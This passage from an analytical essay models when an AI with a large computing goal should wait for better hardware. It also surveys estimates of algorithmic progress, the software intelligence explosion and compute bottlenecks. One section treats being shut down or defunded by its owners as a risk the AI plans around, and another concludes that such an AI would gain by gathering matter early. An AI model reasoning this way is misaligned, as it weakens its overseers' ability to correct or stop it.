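The formula also shows that halving a large job saves exactly one doubling time, and that making it ten times smaller saves about five years at $d$ = 18 months. This is why the 1,000-year job takes only five years longer than the 100-year job.

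### Renting and saving

The buyer in the model can't replace the computer once the job has started. This matters a great deal, since a company that rents computers can move its work to better ones as they appear. Suppose an AI has a constant budget, rents the best computers that the money will get at each moment, and can carry its unfinished work over. The AI then works at a rate of $2^{t/d}$, or $e^{t/t_c}$, and it finishes at the time $T$ when the accumulated work equals $N$:

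$$\int_0^T e^{t/t_c}\,dt = N \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = t_c \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{t_c}\right)$$

If the doubling time is 18 months, the renter finishes the 100-year job in a time $T$ of about 8.3 years, which is about when the buyer would switch on the new computer. If the doubling time is three years, $T$ is 13.8 years, so slow progress still makes the job take longer.

Idling never helps this renter, because work done early doesn't have to be done later. But the AI completes only about 1.3 percent of the job in the first year, and leaving the computers idle for that year would delay the finish by just ten days. The AI does about two thirds of the work in the last 26 months.

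This assumes that the AI loses any money it doesn't spend. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) points out that an AI developer who rents computers has a strong reason to wait as long as possible and then rent a very large number for a short time. If the AI could save its whole budget and spend it in one burst, it would finish the 100-year job after about 6.1 years. To fit that burst into a week, it would have to rent more than 300 times as many computers as its usual budget pays for.

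Two things could limit such a burst. The job may contain steps that must run in sequence, in which case Amdahl's law limits how much the extra computers can speed it up. Enough computers must also be available. Sevilla and colleagues restrict their argument to jobs that need only a small part of the market's capacity, but an AI with an industry-scale goal might need a large part of it.

### Software progress and the length of training runs

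What counts for the job is effective compute, so software progress adds to the growth in the formula. Let $g_H$ and $g_S$ be the continuous growth rates of price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. The threshold becomes

$$t_c = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S}$$

Sevilla and colleagues reached this result from a slightly different question. They consider a developer who must finish training a model by a fixed date and wants as much training as possible from a fixed budget. A later start leaves less time to train but lets the developer buy better chips. The best length for the training run is again $t_c$, which they estimate at 3.6 years with hardware progress alone and 1.2 years with software progress included. If the developer's budget also grows, and newly bought chips can't be added to a run already under way, the best length falls to about six and a half months.

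Epoch AI later updated the calculation with hardware improving 1.35-fold and software 3-fold per year. These rates give a threshold of 8.6 months (90 percent confidence interval: 6.1 to 14.2). Under the waiting formula, the 100-year job then takes 4.2 years, compared with 5.2 years without any hardware progress. So if software kept improving at that pace, a complete halt in hardware progress would delay even this very large job by only about a year. The formula doesn't cover whether software can keep up its pace without more hardware.

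Software also differs from hardware in that a computer can often switch to a better program in the middle of a job. A buyer who can do this should start somewhat earlier, and finishes the 100-year job after 3.8 years instead of 4.2. But Sevilla and colleagues expect developers to choose much of the method at the start of a training run, and a developer who finds a better one halfway through may have to keep the old one or start again.

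Training runs are the best available check on whether anyone follows these formulas. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 runs with known lengths, up to 2023. The longest lasted six months, which fits most of the upper limits that Sevilla and colleagues had calculated. But the data fit the reasoning behind those limits much less well. On average, developers used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years and got about half as much computing for their money as they could have. The very large and very long runs showed the same pattern. Researchers in the online community EleutherAI said they gave little thought to waiting for better hardware, because they couldn't predict when it would come or how good it would be.

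They have a point, because new chips arrive in jumps. If a generation of chips that is $k$ times as fast comes out after a wait of $w$, waiting for it pays only if

$$w < N\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If new chips are twice as fast, waiting for them finishes a job sooner only if they arrive before the old chips would have done half of it. A developer planning a three-month run should therefore wait at most six weeks. New generations appear only every year or two, so in most months a delay that short brings no better chip.

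In a comment on the same analysis, Sevilla wrote that developers mostly weigh a better model against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. He still expected the upper limit of about a year on training time to hold. According to Epoch AI, leading developers' training time has grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027. Until then, their runs are too short for them to benefit from waiting, even if hardware and software improved perfectly smoothly.

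### What an early start is worth

An early start can also produce knowledge. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, recalled running a calculation for a year in 1982 on a computer that cost $100,000. His $400 home computer could later have done it in less than two hours. But he would have learned nothing in 1982 if he hadn't written and tested the program then. (At one year, the job was also below the 26-month threshold, so Gottbrath and colleagues would have told him to start at once.)

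For an AI, this kind of learning could be worth more than the early calculations. Suppose that during the 8.3-year wait for the 100-year job, the AI buys a small computer and uses it to look for a better method. If it finds one that needs half as much work, it finishes 18 months sooner, and the search doesn't delay the job because the AI would have been waiting anyway. A sensible AI would therefore postpone only the expensive part of the job and do the planning, small trials and programming straight away.

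Work toward many goals also produces something useful before it is finished. The buyer in the original model has no results until the last two years. The renter has done about a fifth of the 100-year job after five years, and if the job is to test a large number of possible medicines, the first good one might turn up in that fifth. Starting early can then be better even when it means finishing later.

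The same Centauri Dreams reader also objected that computers improve because people keep buying them. If everyone waited, the sales that pay for better chips would collapse and progress would stop. A small buyer can ignore this, but an AI that controls a large share of the world's spending on chips can't treat $d$ as fixed, since its decision to wait would lengthen the doubling time.

### Kennedy's wait calculation

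People planning trips to the stars face the same problem. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers reach a star after 500 years and find that people who left later in faster ships have already settled there. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) uses "incessant obsolescence" for the worry that a later probe will overtake every earlier one.

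Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that waiting for a faster ship eventually stops getting you there sooner. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe as it passed Pluto. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, arriving after 780.

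The waiting formula gives almost the same numbers if the speed of ships doubles every 100 years, with a threshold of 144 years and a best wait of 638. (Kennedy states growth as 1.4 percent a year, twice the rate that a 100-year doubling implies. The numbers fit if he means growth in energy, since speed rises with the square root of energy.) Missing the best moment delays arrival only slightly in this case too. Kennedy also considered waiting 690 years and then traveling for 100, which gets there ten years later than the best plan.

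A natural limit on speed can shorten the wait. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) calculated that top speeds had doubled every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. At that pace, leaving later means arriving sooner only if the journey would take more than 21.6 years today. But no ship can travel faster than light, so speeds can't keep doubling. Heller concluded that waiting would no longer help once a probe could reach its target in about 20 years.

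A limit on computers would have the same effect, and it would also delay the job. Suppose price-performance doubles every 18 months but stops for good at ten times today's level. The buyer with the 100-year job should then buy a computer after five years, when progress ends, and run it for another ten, finishing in 15 years instead of 10.5. If the AI didn't notice that progress had stopped and waited the planned 8.3 years to buy, the job would take more than 18 years.

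The interstellar problem is harder than the computing problem in one important respect, because a crew can't change engines halfway to Barnard's Star. Kennedy's travellers are therefore like the buyer who keeps one computer. An AI that rents its computers can usually start at once and still benefit from later improvements.

Having rivals does not change the best departure date if the only prize is for finishing first and everyone has the same budget and access to the same technology. A ship that leaves on that date arrives before those that leave earlier or later. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, therefore treats the departure date as a major risk for competing groups, expecting only the first arrivals to be sure of a return on their investment.

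For an AI, waiting makes sense only while rivals don't interfere with each other. A rival that starts early may win customers with unfinished results, buy up scarce chips or use its early work to improve its methods. A rival with twice the money also finishes a large job one doubling time earlier.

### The risk of losing the chance

An AI that waits 8.3 years may never get to start. Its owners may shut it down, cut its budget or give its task to another system. These risks are a reason to start early only if waiting is more dangerous than calculating. If both carry the same risk per year, the plan that finishes soonest is also the most likely to finish.

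Let $\lambda$ be the yearly risk of losing the chance while calculating and $\mu$ the extra yearly risk while waiting. To have the best chance of finishing, the AI should start when the rest of the job would take

$$t_c\,\frac{\lambda + \mu}{\lambda}$$

If waiting is twice as risky as calculating, the longest job worth starting immediately is twice as long, and the AI should start the 100-year job 18 months sooner, after 6.8 years instead of 8.3. If calculating is twice as risky, perhaps because a large computing project attracts attention, it should start 18 months later. Even a large difference in risk changes the best wait only moderately.

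Slow hardware progress also makes the AI less likely to finish, because it exposes the project to danger for longer. With a one-in-ten chance each year of losing everything, the AI has about a 33 percent chance of finishing the 100-year job if the hardware doubling time is 18 months, but only about 15 percent if it is three years. An AI in that position may do better to choose a smaller goal.

### Waiting for a colder universe

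The formulas so far apply to jobs of a definite size. Some goals have no end point, such as creating as many happy minds as possible or learning as much as possible about mathematics. The waiting problem is completely different for these goals, because success depends on the total amount of computing that the available energy can support.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) applies this idea to the Fermi paradox, the question of why humans see no signs of alien civilisations. It suggests that advanced civilisations may be asleep, and calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

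The argument rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the energy that a computer has to give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E \geq kT\ln 2$$

$T$ is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat, and $k$ is a constant of nature. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by making every step reversible, but they still need some erasures to correct errors and clear new memory. The same energy is enough for twice as many erasures at half the temperature.

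The universe's background radiation cools as the universe expands, and is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the temperature will reach a final minimum about $10^{30}$ times lower in about 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy saved until then could erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it could now. They calculate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that time, could support more computing than the whole observable universe could if it were converted today.

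As long as the temperature falls exponentially, nearly all the value comes from the energy spent last. The best wait therefore lasts until the temperature reaches its final minimum, and doesn't depend on balancing the delay against a faster finish. The civilisation could also stop waiting after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors.

Very few people would postpone anything for a trillion years, but Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation running as software could pause itself and experience the wait as an instant. It would also need to have reduced the dangers it faces to almost nothing, and the most obvious danger is a rival that doesn't pause. The hypothesis makes other demanding assumptions. Such civilisations must have arisen long before humanity, be able to spread over large regions and hold them against others, and be coordinated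 well enough that no impatient group spends the energy early. Above all, they must do this without changing the universe in ways that astronomers would notice.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) disputes the hypothesis's physics. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, from the computer's memory into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the entropy has to go into the background radiation. The temperature of that radiation determines the minimum energy needed to erase a bit only if this assumption holds. But the present universe contains many other things that can absorb entropy, including any pair of objects at different temperatures.

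Take a hot object and a cold one. An engine between them can use the flow of heat to clear a computer's memory and push the entropy into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects were from their state of greatest disorder:

$$\text{bits erased} = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{\ln 2}$$

Here $S$ is their entropy at the start and $S_{\max}$ is the most they can hold with the same energy (both in units of $k$). The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

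Bennett and colleagues do find a case in which waiting helps. It applies to a civilisation that has evened out all the temperature differences within its own matter, so that only the difference between that matter and the background remains. If the matter is ten times as hot as the background, using up the difference at once yields 6.7 units of erasure. Waiting until the background has cooled to a tenth of its current temperature yields 94. A civilisation that instead uses each small drop in background temperature as it happens gets almost nothing beyond the first 6.7 units, because the yield from each drop is proportional to the square of the drop.

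But even then, a civilisation could avoid the wait as long as it could find more matter. It could build a large container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use that as the cold object. In this model, a civilisation therefore has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the differences within that matter. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to take control of more matter.

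Both sides rely on simplified physics. Bennett and colleagues concede that a better treatment of the expanding universe might overturn their own conclusion as well as the one they criticise. But they object to the step that produced the factor of $10^{30}$, and Sandberg and colleagues had already acknowledged that something other than energy could be used to erase information, if a civilisation found it unused in nature. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites both the hypothesis and the criticism, and suggests that a civilisation could concentrate its computing at home while sending cheap probes to nearby stars. On the present evidence, an AI that wanted as much computing as possible would have little reason to postpone its computing and good reason to start gathering matter early.

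## How far better software can replace better hardware

The waiting formula makes a halt in hardware progress look almost harmless if software keeps improving 3-fold per year. But software may not improve that fast on unchanged hardware. Researchers disagree about how fast software improves now, and some of the improvement may depend on machines getting bigger every year.

### Measuring software progress

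Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by using the release dates, abilities and training computing of many AI models to estimate how much less computing it takes each year to reach a given level of ability. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed fell by a factor of three per year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

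Ho himself describes the weaknesses of such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). In one of his papers, he assumed that software quality depended only on the date, as if all laboratories had equally good methods. Parker Whitfill objected that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and Ho concedes that this objection may be devastating.

Another method makes fewer assumptions but has very little data. The researcher picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and measures how fast the required computation falls. With so few models, a single pair can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the required computation would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million,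 in a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, used this method on models from 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold per year, including post-training. But this is the rate for matching a level of ability that somebody has already reached, and a developer can do that by training a small model on the output of a bigger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the bigger model's abilities and took only 3 percent as much computing to train. The bigger model has to exist first, so an AI that wants to become better than any existing model can't save hardware this way, and MIRI's figure is too high for it.

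Whitfill and colleagues made another estimate in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report it as 3.5-fold per year for all of training, while Epoch AI lists it as 3-fold, mostly for pre-training, with a range from 2 to 40. Ho's own best guess for all of training is now 10-fold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though he says he might give a different number on another day. A direct comparison of two models implies a lower figure, between 2-fold and 5-fold per year. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of knowledge.

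The lowest estimates come from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain from better software depends on how much computing a developer uses. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper's pre-training results as a gain of 1.5-fold per year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

The last column of the table shows how long price-performance, growing 49 percent a year, would take to match one year of software progress.

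| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Equivalent growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small runs | 1.5× | 21 months | 1.0 years |
| Pre-training, largest runs | 2.5× | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 7.6 months | 2.8 years |
| All of training, Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 3.1 years |
| All of training, Ho's best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 5.8 years |
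| Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months | 7 to 10 years |

In every row, software improves at least as fast as price-performance. If hardware stopped improving and software didn't slow down, an AI with a fixed budget would therefore lose at most half of its growth in effective compute, measured in doublings per year. The loss would be 27 percent if software improved 3-fold per year and 15 percent if it improved 10-fold.

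### Gains that depend on scale

If Ho's guess of 10-fold per year held for the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are rather similar. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models. The rest of the explanation may be that some improvements help more in larger training runs.

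To test this, Gundlach and colleagues first trained small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most improvements cut computing by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. The 2024 estimate had implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

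They then trained Transformers of many sizes and compared them with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. According to Epoch AI's account, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as a Transformer in runs of $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times as much in runs of $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

An advantage like this grows when the errors of the two designs fall at different rates. Suppose the old design's error falls with computing $C$ as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's as $C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ larger. The factor by which the new design saves computing is then proportional to

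$$C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The two measurements imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as computing raised to the power of about 0.42, so ten times the computing makes the advantage about 2.6 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computing of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, the advantage would grow about 1.8-fold per year even if nobody invented anything new. Researchers would record this growth as software progress if they compared each year's Transformers with LSTMs, but would find no progress if they compared them with earlier Transformers.

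Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger runs. If hardware stops growing, developers keep the gains they already have from such changes, but those gains no longer increase.

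However, this is a huge extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP to runs of around $10^{23}$. Epoch AI, apparently using an earlier version of the paper, quotes a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, six times the figure above. Lowering the exponent from 0.42 to 0.30 would produce a difference that large. The experiments also leave out post-training and better data. Epoch AI points out that AI became more capable in the year before February 2026 although training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

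Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how fixed hardware could cap the value of better software. Let $A$ be the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the computing available for training, in suitable units. Capability is then

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T$ = 100 and $A$ = 10, capability is 1,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold raises it to 10,000, as the usual formula for effective compute predicts. Another tenfold improvement adds nothing, because the cluster is too small for the better algorithms. Doubling the compute at that point would quadruple capability. In terms of the bottleneck test, the elasticity of capability has fallen from 1 to 0 with respect to software and risen from 1 to 2 with respect to hardware.

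They also give a reason to doubt that a real AI would be stuck in this way. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger clusters. An AI with a fixed cluster would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that suit it, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. On this view, the 1.5-fold yearly gain in small runs is partly a by-product of work on large ones, and a serious effort to improve small runs might do better. However, nobody has tried this with the resources of a leading developer. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that the improvements which help most at scale take the most computing to discover.

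### The software feedback loop

So far, people have done most of the work of improving AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI did all of it and the hardware stayed the same. Copies of the AI look for better software. When they find some, the same chips can run more copies or train a more capable model. This larger or more capable workforce then looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easiest ones are gone. If the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, progress keeps speeding up, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

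One illustration uses AIs that write research papers on making their own software more efficient. At first the hardware runs one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the two AIs need three months and the four AIs after them need four and a half, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the two AIs need a month and a half and the four AIs need just over a month. Each doubling then takes a quarter less time than the last, and if that could go on forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

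Everything depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the one before. Let $r$ be the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double the software once, researchers have to multiply that total by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the last. Twice as many AIs share the work, so the ratio between the length of one doubling and the length of the last is

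$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if $r$ is greater than 1. With $r$ = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, so progress could be very fast for a while even as it slows. With $r$ = 3 and the same first month, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, which would fit infinitely many doublings into about 81 days. In reality $r$ would fall before then, because software can't improve forever on the same hardware.

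Researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the range to about 1 to 4 because these estimates don't count post-training or new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because fixed hardware limits experiments (the subject of the next section) and keeps researchers from working at new scales, where they could find easy improvements.

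Epoch AI sees errors in both directions in estimates of $r$ for language models. The estimates have used software growth of 3-fold per year, and using 10-fold instead would roughly double them. But some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs. On the rough numbers above, the Transformer's growing advantage would explain about half of a 3-fold yearly gain, so $r$ would be about half as large. Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, but the limits on hardware weren't strong enough to rule it out.

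### How much progress might fit into a year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, forecasts the effect of the feedback loop. It assumes that hardware stays fixed once an AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From that point, it gives about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years' progress into the same period.

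A year of progress here means what developers have recently achieved in a year by improving both hardware and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributes half, so achieving three years of progress in one year through software alone would require six years' worth of software gains.

They ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast when the AI takes over the work, with a median of 8. The returns $r$ range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To reach that median, they started from 1.4 for computer vision. New abilities and post-training raised the estimate to about 4, and the lack of extra hardware for experiments lowered it to 3. They then allowed for discoveries that are only possible at a new scale. Epoch AI had found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every 9 months, while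 a method that holds the level of ability fixed gave 16 months, so they multiplied by 9/16 to get 1.7. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the easy improvements that people will have used up by 2030.

The feedback loop has little effect on the final odds. Suppose that $r$ were exactly 1, so that progress neither accelerated nor slowed down, and software kept improving at its initial higher speed for a year. Ignoring any limit on how good software can get, a speed-up of at least 6 would then be enough for three years of progress, and a speed-up of at least 20 for ten years. Because every doubling within the forecast's range of initial speed-ups is equally likely, the chances of these are 60 and 17 percent. The simulations gave 57 and 18 percent before rounding, so the possible acceleration and slowdown seem to roughly cancel out.

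The forecast therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, for which there is little evidence. Five AI researchers surveyed about it gave estimates ranging from 2-fold to 20-fold for AI progress as a whole. A simple economic formula gave a 15-fold speed-up for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AIs will probably have already made some of the easier improvements.

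Davidson and Houlden also had to guess how much more software can improve. By one estimate, a human brain does about $10^{24}$ FLOP during a lifetime of learning, and they assumed that training the first AI able to take over AI research would need about $10^{28}$. Matching the brain would make training 10,000 times as efficient. Better data and learning methods could add more, and they put the total at between 6 and 16 factors of ten. Even the low end, a millionfold, equals about 15 years of growth in installed capacity at 2.5-fold per year, or 35 years of growth in price-performance. On these assumptions, better software could replace a great deal of hardware, but they call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty.

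### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests of AI. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ($g_A$) divided by the growth rate of research effort ($g_R$). Both are assumed to have tripled each year, so the return is 1. The last factor is how much capability rises with efficiency. It is estimated at 6.5 from the relation between training compute and index scores, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index score.

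The middle factor is the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the index. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that value, an extra point makes research 15 percent more productive, which makes software 15 percent more efficient, which adds about one more point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

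The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At the time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A year later, staff at Anthropic estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a 4-fold gain is 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them roughly 10 times as productive.

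Cunningham and colleagues think 4-fold is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Human labour is also only one input to research, so making people more productive raises research effort by a smaller proportion. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points probably added more than the first. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

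The 15 percent threshold is no firmer, because it changes with the estimate of software progress. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Software growth per year | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 42 percent |
| 2.5× | 18 percent |
| 3× | 15 percent |
| 10× | 7 percent |

If Ho's best guess is right, even 9 percent would be enough, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3-fold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort also grew 10-fold per year, the threshold would be back at 15 percent. So the conclusion that AI is still below the threshold is weak.

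AI that got above the threshold also might not stay there. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, training consists of two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However good it gets at that part, training becomes at most twice as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. They also cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human experts kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each percent.

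### The time it takes to retrain

Many software improvements have no effect until someone trains a new model with them, and pre-training a leading model takes months. A developer could shorten the run by adding chips, but an AI with a fixed cluster can shorten it only by using some of its software gains. In Eth and Davidson's example, an AI could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months.

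Accounting for retraining hardly changes the odds in Forethought's forecast. In a variant of the model, training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical explosion, the pace then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five. Acceleration is slower, but any later slowdown is also more gradual, because the AI can use longer training runs again.

Burtsev's model gives a limit on how fast the loop can amplify a gain. An improvement in AI makes further research more productive, but only after a delay $\tau$, the time it takes to develop and train a successor. Meanwhile, the remaining problems get harder. $R$ is the strength of the first effect divided by the strength of the second, so gains grow from one cycle to the next only if $R$ is greater than 1. If $v$ is the pace of research and $\sigma$ the rate at which problems get harder, the growth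 rate $\lambda$ of an extra gain satisfies

$$\lambda + v\sigma = v\sigma R\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

When $\lambda$ is positive, the left side is larger than $v\sigma$. So $R\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$ must be greater than 1, which means that

$$\lambda < \frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

An extra gain can therefore grow by at most a factor of $R$ per cycle. With $R$ = 2 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 4-fold in a year. With a three-month cycle, the yearly limit is 16-fold if $R$ is 2, but only about 2-fold if $R$ is 1.2.

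In the simplest version of the model, more hardware speeds up research and brings $\lambda$ closer to the limit, but it doesn't change $R$. More hardware can raise the limit only by shortening the cycle. An AI without new hardware could still shorten the cycle by using improvements that need no long training run, such as better instructions, better tools or a short round of post-training. Ho found too little public data on the computing used in post-training to estimate how fast post-training improves.

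## Whether AI research stalls without more computing for experiments

In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would find better methods while the stock of chips stayed fixed, but they would also need those chips to test the methods. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new way of training a language model will work, so they have to train a model with it and look at the result. This takes experimental compute, the computing that AI developers use for trials rather than for final training runs or serving users.

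Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips for experiments, and each test takes 100 of them for a day. It can run ten tests a day, whether it has ten researchers or a million. More researchers could still help by choosing better tests. If one test in 50 leads to an improvement today, perfect choices would make progress at most 50 times as fast with tests of this size. Improvements also get harder to find, so progress on the same chips would eventually slow again.

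Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he sets it out in detail and explains why it doesn't convince him.

### Where the computing goes

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that tenth, since running 70,000 H100 chips for four months at $2 an hour each costs about $400 million.

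The other 90 percent is everything left over, although people usually describe it as experiments. Besides experiments, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count basic research, training data that a company generates with existing models, and models that are never released.

The estimate is rough. It is based on investor documents from September 2024, which could only project the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. It also measures spending instead of calculations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments because of failed jobs and waits between runs. If a dollar of experiments buys half as many calculations as a dollar of final training, the final runs' share of computing rises from 10 to 18 percent, and other research still uses most of it.

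Denain and Wu found a similar split at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market filings reveal what they spend on research computing. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. A company that follows the leaders can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figure fits this idea, but Z.ai's hardly does.

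Anthropic has moved more of its computing into research even though it can't serve all its customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. At least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, up from about half. Anthropic also states in the filing that customers want more computing than it has. It is giving up sales to keep chips for research, so it must expect a lot from that research.

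Running AI researchers also takes chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that coding agents' share of the company's research computing grew 100-fold. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, because it can't exceed 100 percent. The current share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on running such agents. OpenAI warns that such figures don't measure research progress.

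Spending a large share of a research budget on experiments doesn't prove that research would stall without more of them. Cunningham and colleagues derive a rule that a cost-minimising company spends on each input in proportion to its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. If two thirds of the budget goes to computing, 1 percent more computing should speed up research by about 0.67 percent. But the rule covers only small changes. If the amount of research work grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same, the result depends on how well the extra work can substitute for chips.

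### The top speed on fixed hardware

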